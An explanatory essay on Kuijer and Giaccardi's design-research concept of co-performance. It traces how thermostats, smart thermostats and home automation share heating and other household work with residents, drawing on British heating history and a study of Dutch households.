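# Co-performance: Lenneke Kuijer and Elisa Giaccardi on how people and artificial agents share everyday activities

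## What co-performance means and where it comes from

Co-performance is a concept from design research that describes everyday activities, such as heating a home or washing clothes, as something that people and automated devices carry out together, each with different capabilities. For example, on a winter morning a programmable thermostat compares the temperature of the living room with a stored schedule and switches the heating on, perhaps before anyone in the house is awake. Nobody there has judged at that moment that the room needs heat. An occupant may have entered the schedule months earlier, and engineers designed the thermostat to respond to temperature and time of day, but not to what people are wearing or whether they are home. When the occupants come downstairs, they may find the room pleasant, or too warm, or a waste of gas because everyone is about to leave, and they may turn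 the dial. On the co-performance view, the household and the thermostat heat the home together, and people have to work out the right division of roles by living with the device, because nobody can fix it in advance.

The concept comes from two design researchers, Lenneke Kuijer and Elisa Giaccardi. Kuijer, an industrial design engineer, took her doctorate at Delft University of Technology with *Implications of Social Practice Theory for Sustainable Design* (2014) and by 2018 was working at Eindhoven University of Technology. Giaccardi was then at Delft and is now at Politecnico di Milano. Kuijer and Giaccardi (2018) presented *Co-performance* at CHI, the main conference in human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies and designs how people use computers and automated devices. Designers tend to decide how much the device should do and how much the person should do at design time, while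 the device is still in development. Kuijer and Giaccardi argued that much of this division emerges at use time, when people live with the device, and that designers should leave room for it to change.

### Practices and performances

The argument rests on practice theory, a family of social theories that study practices rather than individuals and their choices. A social practice is a shared, materially supported way of doing something, such as cooking, heating a house or holding a meeting. The most cited definition comes from the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who described a practice as a routinised type of behaviour made up of interconnected elements: bodily activities, mental activities, things and their use, background understanding, know-how, states of emotion, and motivational knowledge. In cooking, these would include chopping and stirring, attention to timing, the pans and the stove,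 a sense of when the onions are done, and the appetite that motivates the cook.

Elizabeth Shove, Mika Pantzar and Matt Watson later reduced the list to materials, competences and meanings, and added an account of how these elements hold together. In their account, as Morley (2016) summarises it in *Technologies Within and Beyond Practices*, a practice exists when practitioners actively integrate the three kinds of element, and it changes when the elements or the links between them change. Performers do the integrating, so whether a device can do any of it becomes important later.

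Practice theorists also distinguish a practice from its performances. A performance is one occasion when somebody carries out the practice, such as cooking tonight's dinner. The practice is what lets people say "cooking" and understand each other, and it outlasts any single dinner. Each depends on the other. The shared idea of cooking guides tonight's cook, who has to interpret it for the ingredients and time available, and the practice consists entirely of all the dinners people have cooked.

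Kuijer and Giaccardi illustrate this with the microwave oven. A cook with a bag of raw ingredients would normally use pots and a stove, but if the ingredients come already mixed in a plastic container, heating them in a microwave often makes more sense. Each microwaved dinner is only a local reinterpretation of what cooking requires, but over the years millions of them made the microwave an acceptable way to prepare a meal. The calorie similarly went from a novel concept to an ordinary part of healthy eating. Performances therefore change the standard for what counts as a good performance.

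In this tradition, agency is exerted through performing. The philosopher Theodore Schatzki distinguished two kinds. The first is causal agency, which means making something happen or helping to. The second is doing something that, in the situation at hand, amounts to performing an action and also carries on the practice to which the action belongs. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues, 2026), a study that Giaccardi co-wrote, gives the example of an autonomous wheelchair at an airport. The wheelchair has causal agency when it moves a person from one place to another. If it navigates the terminal and accompanies a passenger with reduced mobility to the boarding area, it also contributes to the practice of assisting passengers. Almost any object has causal agency, but the claim of co-performance is that some devices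 take part in the second kind as well.

### What practice-based design research left out

Practice theory had already reached HCI by 2018, and it appealed to researchers because it took the material world seriously. Kuijer and Giaccardi thought it treated material things too much alike. A chair, a door and a thermostat all counted as "materials" with the same status, and only people counted as performers. Kuijer and Giaccardi cite two influential papers. In one, Ylva Fernaeus and colleagues described people as users who act, decide and give meaning, and artefacts as resources for that action. In the other, Kari Kuutti and Liam Bannon also held that human actors produce practices, but they left open what role artefacts have in practices and what designers can achieve by changing them. Kuijer and Giaccardi took up these questions. Unlike a chair, a device with sensors, programs and actuators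 can act when nobody is present or paying attention.

Other HCI researchers had looked closely at what devices do. Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo studied owners of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, who had to work out how it operated and then arrange their rooms so that it could clean. Marco Rozendaal's prototype jacket for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder mirrored the wearer's stress, helped with deep breathing, and restricted movement when stress ran too high. Laura Devendorf and Kimiko Ryokai had people build objects by hand from the instructions normally sent to a 3D printer. Kuijer and Giaccardi found this research useful, but it lacked a developed account of what makes an arrangement between person and device appropriate. Any such judgements were implicit or at best descriptive, so they gave designers little help with new devices.

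### The concept, step by step

Kuijer and Giaccardi begin their own account with Reckwitz's idea that the knowledge sustaining a practice resides in the "body/minds" of the people who perform it. They extend the term "body/minds" to devices. A thermostat contains know-how about how much gas will warm a room by one degree. It also contains assumptions about what a properly heated room is, because its developers had to build some in. On this account, design gives material form to particular ideas about appropriate performance.

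In use, the device acts on those ideas under particular circumstances. Each time it heats, it combines a sensed temperature, fuel, water, radiators and the know-how of directing heat, while people open windows, put on sweaters and override settings. Kuijer and Giaccardi depart here from earlier practice theory, which treated combining such elements as something human practitioners did. They call the device an artificial performer and what it and people do together a co-performance.

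The joint performances then feed back into the practice, as the microwaved dinners did. People come to see some of what the device does as normal, and designers take this for granted in the next generation of devices. Kuijer and Giaccardi call this the recursive relation between design and use, meaning that design decisions shape everyday practice, which then shapes later designs. Their example is a century of home heating, in which the new ability to supply fuel around the clock helped change what people considered a properly heated house.

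Appropriateness means what works and makes sense in a given situation, and Kuijer and Giaccardi hold that judging it is ultimately up to people. A device can be disposed towards one way of doing things, but it cannot judge whether the result is good or acceptable. That judgement is cultural and ethical, may differ between people, and matters most when circumstances are unusual.

Kuijer and Giaccardi also write, somewhat loosely, of thermostats making judgements, but they clarify that when a thermostat switches the heating on, people in the development process have already made the judgement, at a distance from the room. The human judgement involved is therefore not necessarily the user's. An occupant who turns the dial may make the final judgement, but an engineer who has never seen the house often makes the hour-by-hour ones.

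Their claim that devices are "capable of learning" also needs careful reading, because it covers two processes. Within a household, a thermostat with a machine learning program records when people come and go, compares its predictions with what its sensors register, and adjusts its schedule. Across product generations, manufacturers redesign thermostats based on how well earlier models worked, and Kuijer and Giaccardi regard the updated product as embodying lessons from many past performances. A simple programmable thermostat learns only in this second sense, and there the word is partly figurative, because the designers learn while the unit on the wall stays the same.

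How a device adapts within a household depends on what its sensors pick up there. Improvement across generations of devices can be large and fast, but a small number of professionals carry it out, and everyone gets the same product. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues, summarising Kuijer's earlier work, add that people acquire contextual judgement by growing up and living among others, an enculturation that devices lack however quickly they improve. A task therefore changes when it passes from a person to a machine, with both gains and losses, and "better" seldom describes the change adequately.

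### How it differs from neighbouring ideas

Kuijer and Giaccardi contrast co-performance first of all with "smartness", the idea behind devices sold on the promise of taking over work and compensating for human failings. They object that smartness credits the achievement to the device's supposed autonomy and leaves little room for the intelligence of the people present. On this view, the natural remedy for a device that performs badly is more sensors and better predictions. A designer taking a co-performance perspective could equally hand the judgement back to the occupants.

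Kuijer and Giaccardi also object to the word "smart", because applying human terms to technology risks creating unrealistic expectations of it. They see this as the reverse of a problem Lucy Suchman had identified when she criticised designers in the early days of AI for viewing people too much in terms of machines. Their own vocabulary is open to the same criticism. "Body/minds", "learning" and "performers" are all words for people, and they even count it as an advantage that categories once used only for humans can now apply to devices. They partly avoid the problem by insisting that the capabilities of people and devices differ in kind.

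A second group of ideas concerns how objects influence conduct. Madeleine Akrich's term "script" refers to the assumptions about users and their behaviour that designers build into an object. Fischer et al., who observed engineers at two robot laboratories over six months, start from the related position that designers hold preconceptions about users and design in ways that encourage real users to conform to them. Technological mediation, which Kuijer and Giaccardi associate with the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, concerns how technologies shape people's experience and action. Kuijer and Giaccardi argue that both scripts and mediation focus on what the artefact leads *people* to do, think or feel, and they want to examine what the artefact does as well. For example, a script analysis of a thermostat might look at how its display nudges someone towards a lower setting, but it would have less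 reason to consider the heating that comes on at three in the morning when nobody is looking.

Kuijer and Giaccardi illustrate the difference with a visitor who might either imply that your home is untidy or tidy it according to their own standards. Tidying it is a different kind of imposition, which theories of steering and persuasion do not quite capture.

The most similarly named concept is Wendy Mackay's co-adaptation, in which users and technology adapt to each other. Kuijer and Giaccardi read it as promoting designs that keep users in control of everything the artefact does, an aim they do not share. Few people want to decide how much gas it takes to warm a room by one degree, and Kuijer and Giaccardi consider delegating such decisions harmless or even welcome. They call for people and devices to "judge and shape together" what suits the circumstances. Taken literally, the phrase conflicts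 with their view that devices cannot judge what is appropriate. It makes sense if the device acts on a built-in disposition and the people present can then accept, correct or work around what it does.

### Can a device perform a practice?

A sceptic could agree that thermostats greatly affect how people heat their homes but deny that thermostats perform anything. Reckwitz's list of elements includes emotions and motivational knowledge, and a thermostat has neither. It does not want a warm room, and it has nothing at stake if the pipes freeze. On this view, a device is a complex example of the "things" on the list, and calling it a performer confuses an instrument with the person whose purpose it serves.

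Kuijer and Giaccardi raise the objection themselves, but their answer is unclear. In the introduction, they say that their approach entails "acknowledging computational artifacts as performers of practices in their own right". But in the theory section, citing the emotions and motives on Reckwitz's list, they write that artefacts "cannot be considered performers in their own right". Cooking has a point only because human bodies need and enjoy food, and the veterans' jacket only because a person needs to calm down. Near the end, they ask for a vocabulary that treats such devices as "a category in their own right" rather than as second-rate copies of people.

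As worded, the first two statements contradict each other. They can be reconciled if "in their own right" refers to the character and consequences of a device's doings, not to their meaning. On this reading, Kuijer and Giaccardi hold that the meaning comes entirely from human ends, but that the doings still have a character and consequences of their own, which an account of human use would miss. The third passage supports this reading, since it is about distinct capabilities, not independent purposes. The resulting thesis is weaker than the introduction suggests, because a device performs only as a party to a joint performance in which people supply the motives and the meaning.

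Influencing a practice is not enough to earn a device even this limited status. Kuijer and Giaccardi say that performances exert agency because they shape practices, but plenty of inert objects shape practices too. In their own heating example, gas pipes and valves take over the role of adding fuel, yet a pipe is hardly a performer. Morley points out that even a roof does something useful while nobody attends to it. The better criterion is integration, which Shove and colleagues assigned to practitioners. A thermostat registers a condition, relates it to a stored idea of how things should be, and acts on several materials at once. A chair does none of this, so the criterion separates the two, which was the original aim. Simple automatic valves remain a borderline case.

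Kuijer had worked on the problem in a book chapter, *Automated artefacts as co-performers of social practices* (2018), which takes the washing machine as its case. In a thought experiment, she supposes that automated artefacts perform practices alongside people and considers what this implies for the history of laundering and the part designers played in it. She argues that existing practice theories can accommodate the supposition "with some stretching". She offers the idea as a way to understand how laundering changed, not as a discovery about washing machines, so it should be judged by what it reveals about that change. The chapter appeared in *Social Practices and Dynamic Non-Humans*, a volume edited by Maller and Strengers that addresses the wider question of whether practices need humans at all.

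Reckwitz left this unsettled. He wrote that artefacts participate in practices just as human beings do, but also that their status cannot be completely equal to that of human agents when they can be effective only insofar as people "handle" them. That condition fits a frying pan much better than a washing machine halfway through its cycle, so his argument for inequality is weaker in the cases that interest Kuijer. The argument does not fail entirely, because he also pointed to the embodied understanding that people bring, which no amount of automation supplies.

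More recently, Maller (2025), in *Proposing a Gradient of Humanism/Non-Humanism*, suggested that scholars stop sorting practice theories into humanist and post-humanist camps and instead use a sliding scale, on which the importance of humans varies with the practice and the question under study. She is willing to call some animals performers, and allows that technologies may at least share skills and meanings with people. She leaves for future debate whether there could be practices with no humans in them. A gradient makes the dispute less divisive, but scholars still have to decide where a technology such as a thermostat belongs on it, and why.

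Morley offers an alternative that includes machines in the analysis without treating them as performers. Her cases are central heating and "dark" factories, which are automated plants that can run unlit and unheated because no operators need to be there. She argues that a machine's operation is not itself a practice if it involves no bodily activity. She prefers to reserve the word "practice" for activities that their practitioners would recognise and find meaningful. The machine is still tied to many practices, such as those of the engineers who maintain it, the managers who plan around it and the residents who set the timer. Morley calls the whole sequence of human activity and machine operation, ordered in time and directed at an end such as a warm house, an "extended process".

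Her account can explain much of what interests Kuijer and Giaccardi. She speculates that largely automated processes may be more stable and easier to standardise than those people re-enact every day, yet quicker to change when someone decides to redesign them, because updating software can be faster than learning a bodily skill. This kind of change closely resembles learning across product generations, and her explanation of it requires no artificial performers. Her vocabulary also avoids the problem with the phrase "in their own right".

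The two accounts differ on how to classify a boiler warming an empty house. Morley sees this as a machine operation, decoupled from what people are doing at the time but connected to their practices through set-up, maintenance and the comfort it provides later. Kuijer and Giaccardi count it as a performance of home heating, which can make heating an empty house seem normal if it happens often enough.

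## Home heating: what changes when a device takes over a judgement

Kuijer and Giaccardi develop their argument using home heating, one of the oldest areas of daily life in which people have passed work to devices. They trace how adding fuel and deciding when the house needs heat changed in British homes over about a century. Residents did both jobs in the 1920s, but by 2018 a gas supply and a smart thermostat could do them without the residents.

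| System | Who or what adds fuel | Who or what decides when to heat | What the decision can take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal fire | Resident, in batches | Resident | Whatever a person in the room notices |
| Gas fire | Pipes and valves, continuously | Resident, who must also remember to turn it off | Whatever a person in the room notices |
| Programmable thermostat | Pipes and valves | Thermostat, following a schedule | Room temperature and time of day |
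| Smart thermostat | Pipes and valves | Thermostat, following predicted patterns | Also movement, phone location, weather and other sensor data |

The history comes mostly from *'That's when we started using the living room'* (Kuijer and Watson, 2017), an earlier study of council housing (homes built by the local authority, mostly for rent) in Stocksbridge, a steel town near Sheffield. The council built about 1,285 houses there between 1923 and 1968. Kuijer and Watson compared the floor plans of successive estates, read the national and local housing guidelines, and held eleven individual and four group interviews with residents. For the present day, Kuijer and Giaccardi analysed nine detailed designs for smart home thermostats, found by searching the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, between August 2016 and August 2017. They studied the published designs and did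 not follow households using them.

Kuijer and Watson's historical study began from the fact that energy use for heating has not fallen in line with gains in efficiency. An open coal hearth in the early 1900s delivered only about 14% of its heat to the room, while a new British gas boiler has to be at least 86% efficient, and insulation has improved too. Homes must therefore be using more heat. But new houses had become smaller since the 1950s, and a survey of centrally heated homes found no rise in thermostat settings between 1984 and 2007. The remaining explanation was that people were heating more rooms for longer, and Kuijer and Watson tried to find out why.

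### From coal to gas

To heat a room with a coal fire, someone had to carry in the coal, lay paper and sticks, light them, wait for the room to warm and keep adding fuel. That person could see who was in the room and judge whether to add more coal. When everyone went out or went to bed, the fire died because nobody was there to add fuel. Most of the Stocksbridge houses had fireplaces in most rooms, but a local committee reported in 1945 that tenants lit the bedroom ones only when someone was sick.

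Pipes and valves supplied the fuel for a gas fire, so the resident only had to turn the fire on and off. One resident, whose household got its first gas fire in 1969, remembered it as "instant" and "wonderful", and was glad to stop carrying coal across a yellow carpet. Two working couples began heating their homes in the morning after they switched from coal to gas, since lighting a coal fire for the hour before work would have made little sense. But gas could also save heat, because people no longer had to bank the fire, which meant piling up coal to keep it smouldering until they needed it again.

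Gas fires also differed from coal fires in that they kept burning when nobody tended them. Kuijer and Giaccardi suppose that people sometimes left the gas on overnight or while they were out, by accident or to see what it was like, and that some came to expect a warm room when they walked in. They acknowledge that no systematic research tracks this process and call their account "somewhat speculative".

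They then ask what would have happened if the designers of early gas fires had kept the habit of adding fuel in batches. Such a fire might have burned for an hour and then stopped until somebody pressed a button. Residents would still have escaped the coal dust, but they would have gone on deciding whether the room needed more heat. If they forgot about the fire, the room would have gone cold instead of staying warm with nobody in it. Kuijer and Giaccardi do not try to show that people would have preferred this. In practice, gas fires freed residents from carrying fuel and also kept burning without anyone deciding again that they should. The question is useful because it separates these two changes.

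### When the thermostat decides

The thermostat took over the decision of when to heat. Hilda, a Stocksbridge resident born in 1934, told Kuijer and Watson that she "leaves" her central heating when she goes out and turns it down at night. Unlike her old coal fire, it does not go out, and it will "come on" by itself if the temperature falls below the one she has set. A programmable thermostat stores a schedule as well as a set temperature.

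A thermostat senses less than a person does and has fewer ways to respond. Somebody who feels cold can put on a jumper, move around or close a window, but a thermostat can only turn up the heating. If someone leaves a door open, the heating burns more gas to hold the temperature, whereas a person might have shut the door. Kuijer and Giaccardi describe the result as a shift from heating people to heating spaces, which takes more energy. They add that people now rely more on the number on the dial when judging whether a room is comfortable.

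Morley does not regard thermostats as performers, but she supports Kuijer and Giaccardi on this point. She writes that machines able to hold a set temperature helped first raise the question of what the indoor temperature should be. Scientists then defined comfortable conditions, and their definitions became a reason to install systems that could maintain those conditions in any weather. She also warns against simple stories of machines "taking over" human tasks, since labour-saving devices have often brought new work or higher standards.

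Many households did not hand the judgement over completely. In a review of research on how people use home thermostats, Peffer, Pritoni and colleagues found that nearly half do not use the programming features. In these homes, the thermostat may keep the temperature steady, but somebody still has to decide when to change it.

Smart thermostats are meant to make better heating decisions by using more information. The designs that Kuijer and Giaccardi discuss draw on skin temperature and sweat from wearable sensors, phone location, movement in the house, electricity use and weather, and some use machine learning to find a household's patterns. Kuijer and Giaccardi object that designers concentrate on improving the device's judgement and seldom ask whether the device should be making it. This is a fair description of most of the nine designs, although one gave households personalised recommendations.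 They pay less attention to a point in the designers' favour, which is that smart thermostats typically aim to save energy as well as provide comfort. A thermostat that turns the heating off in an empty house would avoid some of the waste that earlier systems made possible.

### Did heating at night become normal?

According to Kuijer and Giaccardi, the continuous gas supply contributed to a new norm of keeping the heating on while people are asleep or out. They support this by comparing two standards. The Parker Morris report, a set of national housing guidelines from 1961, assumed that the heating would be off at night and based its cost calculations on at most 16 hours of heating a day. As the present-day standard, they cite an EU directive on eco-labels for thermostats, under which it is supposedly acceptable for indoor temperatures never to drop below 16°C.

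However, the source they cite for the directive is a US Environmental Protection Agency page about thermostats under Energy Star, an American energy-efficiency label. An archived copy of the page, *Programmable Thermostats*, gives a pre-programmed heating temperature of no more than 70°F when people get up, and a reduction of at least 8°F for the night. Energy Star's requirements for manufacturers show that thermostats had to leave the factory with these settings. The default night setting could therefore be at most 62°F, or about 16.7°C, and it is wrong to read this figure as a minimum temperature for the home. The requirement was not a European rule either. The EU took part in Energy Star, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 106/2008* (2008) applied only to office equipment.

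Kuijer and Watson had described the figure more accurately, as a default of "up to 16.7 °C", though they also called Energy Star a European label. Their interviews give little support to a general norm of heated sleeping. Of the seven residents who discussed their current central heating, six did not routinely heat their bedrooms at night, and four of those kept the bedroom heating off all the time. The exception was John, born in 1943, whose family heated the whole house day and night and no longer wore pyjamas. Seven people in one town are too few to show whether the norm exists, and a house can have its heating on low while the bedrooms stay cold. Still, Kuijer and Watson concluded only that heated sleeping seemed to be emerging, and that official advice was encouraging it. Britain's National Health Service, for example, recommended that everyone over 65 keep their bedroom at 18°C all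 night. Kuijer and Giaccardi were less careful in the 2018 paper, where they treated heated sleeping as an established norm.

### How much did the devices cause?

Handing work to pipes and appliances is one of three causes that Kuijer and Watson give for the growth in heating. Another is that housing committees recommended extra rooms so that families could cook, eat, wash, study and sleep in separate spaces. Activities that had once taken place around a single fire spread through the house, and people began to want heat in more places.

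The remaining cause is that people spent more time sitting indoors. John's family hardly used their living room until they bought a television for the 1953 cup final. Children played outside less and stayed in education longer. A bedroom where a teenager does homework needs more heating than one used only for sleep. In some cases the need came before the device. For example, John put in central heating after his second child was born, because the family now "needed to heat two bedrooms".

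Kuijer and Giaccardi accept that other factors besides the new way of supplying fuel contributed to the change. They mention the discovery of natural gas and the push to pipe it into homes, concerns about public health, the spread of television and rising levels of education. Their claim that continuous supply contributed is well supported, because it would have made little sense for a household to stay up feeding a coal fire to keep the house warm all night.

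It is much harder to show that people came to regard heating an empty house as proper because their heating systems were already doing it. This is the part of the argument that depends most on co-performance. The Stocksbridge interviews show people heating at new times once it became easier, but convenience would explain that equally well. The case study also centres on 1920 to 1970, while central heating became commonplace in Britain only in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Museum of the Home's *How central heating changed our lives*. Some interviews cover later decades, but most of the years in which thermostats could have changed people's expectations fall outside the study's main period. A better test would be to compare how ideas of a properly heated home changed in similar households with the same gas supply but different controls.

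### Mistakes that people correct or get used to

Kuijer and Giaccardi describe one way a device could change expectations. Because a thermostat cannot take account of everything that matters, its designers have to make assumptions about when people are home and what they will be doing and wearing. These assumptions fail when a resident falls ill, gets stuck in traffic or throws an unplanned party, and the thermostat then heats too much, too little or at the wrong time. Kuijer and Giaccardi call these cases "mistakes", and the quotation marks are theirs.

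When a thermostat makes a mistake, residents can override it, change its settings, or get used to the result. Someone whose house stays warm overnight may decide they like getting up in a warm house, and someone who gets hot while cleaning may take off a layer and leave the heating alone. If enough households adapt in this way, the practice of home heating changes to suit what the device can do.

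Kuijer and Giaccardi do not explain in detail why people correct some mistakes and accept others. One likely reason is that people notice too little heat more readily than too much. They complain about a cold living room straight away, but nobody feels that an empty house is too warm, and the cost only appears later as part of a bill. This would help explain why standards rose, and it suggests that people might correct a device more often if it showed them what it did while they were out.

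### From the resident to the designer

The developers who make the judgement for residents rely on other experts. Kuijer and Giaccardi mention P. O. Fanger, whose research on optimal indoor climates, from around the 1970s, strongly influenced the design of heating systems. They also find several seemingly unquestioned assumptions in smart thermostat designs: that daily life follows predictable patterns, that movement means somebody is home, that people want stable temperatures, that they forget to turn the heating down when they leave, and that they always want to come back to a warm room. These assumptions are reasonable for many households but will be wrong for some. According to Kuijer and Giaccardi, the expectations behind them partly come from earlier heating technology.

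The philosopher Albert Borgmann had also written about the move from fireplaces to central heating in developing his idea of the device paradigm. He worried that when devices take over such work, people lose their bodily engagement with it and become detached. Kuijer and Giaccardi think he somewhat romanticises solid-fuel heating, which was hard work and bad for health and the environment. Still, for *Low carbon heating transitions and Actor Network Theory*, Ambrose, Davies and colleagues collected 30 oral histories in Rotherham, a former coal mining town, and found that the coal fire had powerfully shaped domestic life in the decades after the Second World War.

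Borgmann stresses that a fireplace requires somebody's presence. Kuijer and Giaccardi are more interested in how central heating can warm an empty house, which over time changes what people mean by a properly heated home. They also trace heating decisions back to the designers, whose ideas about heating may conflict with those of the residents.

Their example of such a conflict is a link between the Nest smart thermostat and the Jawbone UP, a wristband that tracked sleep and movement. When the wristband detected that its wearer was asleep, the thermostat lowered the bedroom to a supposedly ideal sleeping temperature, which the Jawbone system put between 18.3 and 22.2°C. They trace this range to national health recommendations and sleep research, and note that other researchers dispute the advice. A Dutch newspaper review they cite reported that the system did not allow a sleep setting below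 15.5°C. The link might have saved energy for someone who usually kept the bedroom warmer than the recommended range, but for the Stocksbridge residents who slept with the heating off, it would have meant heating a room they preferred cold.

A resident can reject advice on a leaflet more easily than advice that a device is already carrying out. Kuijer and Giaccardi give three reasons why a device's suggestions carry particular authority:

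- Devices can do things that people could not do before, such as heating a house all night without attention, and once people expect this they find it hard to manage without the device.
- The settings usually represent expert opinion with some scientific evidence behind it.
- The designers made the relevant judgements earlier and somewhere else, so residents cannot contest them directly.

Kuijer and Giaccardi compare such a device to a visitor who tidies your home to their own standards. You could argue with the visitor about those standards. An override button lets a resident reject tonight's temperature, but it gives them no way to question why the designers chose that range.

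This is what Kuijer and Giaccardi mean by a growing power imbalance between designers and residents. The danger is greatest for people whose lives differ from the mainstream, because a small group of professionals makes these decisions for a very large number of homes. The argument would apply even if every designer meant well.

### What designers could do instead

Kuijer and Giaccardi draw three main implications for design. Designers should give people and devices roles that suit their different capabilities. People can move around the house, handle all kinds of objects and improvise, while a device can monitor conditions and adjust the fuel supply at any hour. Designers should also let these roles change in use, so that residents can correct the way the home is heated if they find it inappropriate. Finally, designers should ask whose idea of appropriate heating will prevail, and treat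 this as an ethical question as well as a technical one.

The closest example to what Kuijer and Giaccardi have in mind is a thermostat for shared workplaces. In *Log it While it's Hot*, Snow, Auffenberg and schraefel (2017) proposed a "smarter thermostat" that explicitly shares with occupants the decision about when to heat or cool a space. Kuijer and Giaccardi see this as a good argument for giving the complex social part of the judgement back to people. In a home, a similar thermostat might detect a sudden drop in temperature and ask the resident before adding heat. The resident could then close the open door, put on a jumper, or agree that the room needs warming. The device would still monitor the temperature and control the gas.

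The proposal shows that designers can divide the work differently, but its implications are only the start of a research agenda. Kuijer and Giaccardi say the concept "shows potential" to become a set of design methods, but they do not test any, and they give no figures on whether sharing the decision saves energy or makes people more comfortable. Sharing it also means interrupting people with questions, and part of the appeal of central heating is that they do not have to think about it. Devices that are open to change may also help some residents more than others. Kuijer and Giaccardi note that skilled users are better able to modify their devices, and if nearly half of people never program a thermostat, adding more settings will do little to give them back control.

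Sharing the decision with the occupants also does not settle which occupant decides. People in the same office or family often disagree about the temperature, and the person who responds to the thermostat's prompt may not be the one who is cold.

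## How later researchers used the idea in homes, with personal agents and in art

*The everyday enactment of interfaces* (2023), published five years after Kuijer and Giaccardi's paper, is the fullest study of co-performance in real homes. Van Beek, Giaccardi and colleagues studied 11 households in the Netherlands to learn what happens when an automated home does something its residents find inappropriate.

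### Eleven households with heat pumps

The researchers chose households that had a heat pump and some other automation, such as lights with motion sensors or ventilation that responds to carbon dioxide. Nine households rented their homes and two owned them. Six of the rented homes were terraced social housing completed in 2020, all with the same installation. In another rented house, the heat pump had broken down and a gas boiler provided the heat.

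A heat pump runs most efficiently when the water it sends round the house is not much warmer than the source it draws heat from, so it heats rooms slowly and steadily. In a well-insulated house, residents cannot change the temperature quickly. Bas, one of the tenants (all names are pseudonyms), found that turning up the thermostat when he came home did not give him a comfortable evening on the couch, so he learned to turn it up in the morning instead.

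Van Beek visited the homes in March and April 2022, for about an hour and a half each. In each home, he interviewed one or two adults and filmed a tour of the house, during which the adults re-enacted their daily routines. The film let the researchers study the rooms and devices as well as what people said about them.

They looked in particular for crises of routine, Reckwitz's term for moments when people's usual way of doing things fails and they must find another. In their account, a crisis begins when what residents find appropriate conflicts with what designers built the device to do. The conflict interrupts a routine, such as sleeping or showering, and the residents respond by changing something. Van Beek and colleagues call this change a reconfiguration.

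They interpreted "crisis" quite broadly, to include events that residents described as exceptional, moments of uncertainty, improvisation, and clear departures from the intended use. Such departures go beyond Reckwitz's idea, because people can ignore instructions without being at a loss. Robert's wife, for example, opened the bedroom windows every morning against official advice, and nothing suggests that she was unsure what to do.

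### What went wrong, and what residents did about it

Some conflicts arose because a rule that was sensible in general didn't suit the moment. The fans in Gemma and Gideon's bedroom came on when the temperature drifted from its setting, to correct it faster. This could happen at any hour, and when the noise woke them, they had to press buttons to stop it before they could go back to sleep.

Other conflicts arose because residents and designers had different measures of success. Louise wanted to lower the heating when she went out, but her system kept the temperature steady. This can make technical sense, because turning down the heating in a well-insulated house for a few hours may save little energy, and warming the house up again can take a long time. Kuijer and Giaccardi argue that such a system can make heating an empty room seem normal, but it still seemed wrong to Louise, who tried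 to save energy wherever she could.

Sensors also responded to events irrelevant to the household. A neighbour's cat walked past Robert and Barbara's house at night and set off the automatic lights, which woke them.

Residents dealt with such problems in three ways. Some did the device's job by hand. Dustin left his thermostat on, "assuming that it's doing something", but opened windows or switched on an extra heater when he was uncomfortable. Others changed their surroundings. Gideon's automatic sunshade kept opening and closing with the wind on summer evenings when the children were trying to sleep, so the family put up a manual shade inside the window.

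The remaining option was to reprogram the system. Ventilation noise kept Rudolph's son awake, and together they found a web page meant for engineers where they could make the system quieter for a while. Sebastian owned his house and had installed the heat pump himself, so he could change its control settings permanently. This stopped the pump from repeatedly starting up loudly and shutting off when the house needed little heat.

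### A shade that turns on a light

Van Beek and colleagues use these cases to rethink what an interface is. In HCI, the word usually refers to something a designer has made for people to operate, such as a touchscreen on the wall. Van Beek and colleagues start instead from what the sociologist Andrew Pickering called the problem of "matching people to things". An enacted interface is a lasting match that residents create through use, and it can include habits and objects the designers never planned for.

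Their clearest example is in the utility room of Rudolph and his wife Alice. The lamp there comes on automatically, which is convenient when you walk in with your hands full. But it stays off if the sensor registers some daylight, even when there is too little to see inside the cupboard. Rudolph and Alice fitted a shade that they roll down by hand to darken the room so that the lamp comes on.

The shade has no electronics and does nothing until someone lowers it. The enacted interface therefore consists of the shade, the act of lowering it, and the light's response. Rudolph and Alice changed what the sensor could detect without changing the program.

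Other enacted interfaces relied on the body or on animals. Gemma waved at the bathroom sensor from the toilet when the light went out. Louise distrusted the display on her wall, which showed everything as "good" while she could feel a draught. She judged the underfloor heating by feeling it with her bare feet and watching where her dog lay down.

In *Making a scene* (2023), the same researchers presented six situations from these homes as film screenplays, with devices as characters. The format shows how the timing of people and devices can differ. For example, the landing light in Laura and Michael's house was programmed to go off after a few minutes, but their youngest child wanted it on while he slept. Each night Laura and Michael locked the light on at his bedtime and unlocked it when they went to bed. The residents' lines come from the interviews, sometimes reordered, but the researchers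 reconstructed what the devices were doing from their own knowledge and from conversations with technicians.

### Successful co-performance or bad design?

A sceptic could read these findings as a list of defects. An ordinary switch would have lit Alice's cupboard, and a night setting would have kept the bedroom fans quiet. On this view, residents who had to make up for poor design were not part of a successful joint performance.

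Van Beek and colleagues argue that designers can never fully anticipate what will be appropriate in a particular home, so some conflicts will occur however good the predictions become. They expect user-centred designers to see each crisis as a failed prediction and try to prevent the next one, but point out that crises also give residents a chance to arrange things to suit themselves better. They therefore recommend that designers make devices easier to adjust and experiment with, and that technicians and building owners learn from residents what goes wrong.

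This is a good answer for Laura's landing light. No designer could have known how her son liked to sleep, and the lock let the family deal with it easily. It is much less convincing for Gemma and Gideon's hot water. By default, their boiler heated one batch every 24 hours, which was not enough for a family of six. One child had a cold shower, and the parents began planning their own showers around the boys' football practice. *Making a scene* treats this plan as an enacted interface, because the boiler no longer runs empty. But the family did all the adapting, and anyone who knew how many people would live there could have predicted the shortage. Gemma concluded that "our family is too large for this house".

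The concept needs a way to tell these cases apart. Van Beek and colleagues let residents judge what is appropriate, but tenants who cannot replace a boiler may just be settling for a workaround. One test would be to offer them a conventional solution, such as a light switch or a larger boiler, and see whether they keep the workaround.

*Making a scene* acknowledges that crises are a nuisance and suggests making them smaller. For example, a boiler could lower the water temperature slightly as the hot water ran low, so that the family noticed before somebody had a cold shower.

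### How far the evidence goes

The study shows convincingly that people find inventive ways to live with automation, but it cannot show how often they need to. Van Beek did not see the crises himself and relied on residents' memories. Since he asked about difficulties and changes, he probably heard less about days when everything worked. He also did not interview the children, although several stories are about them.

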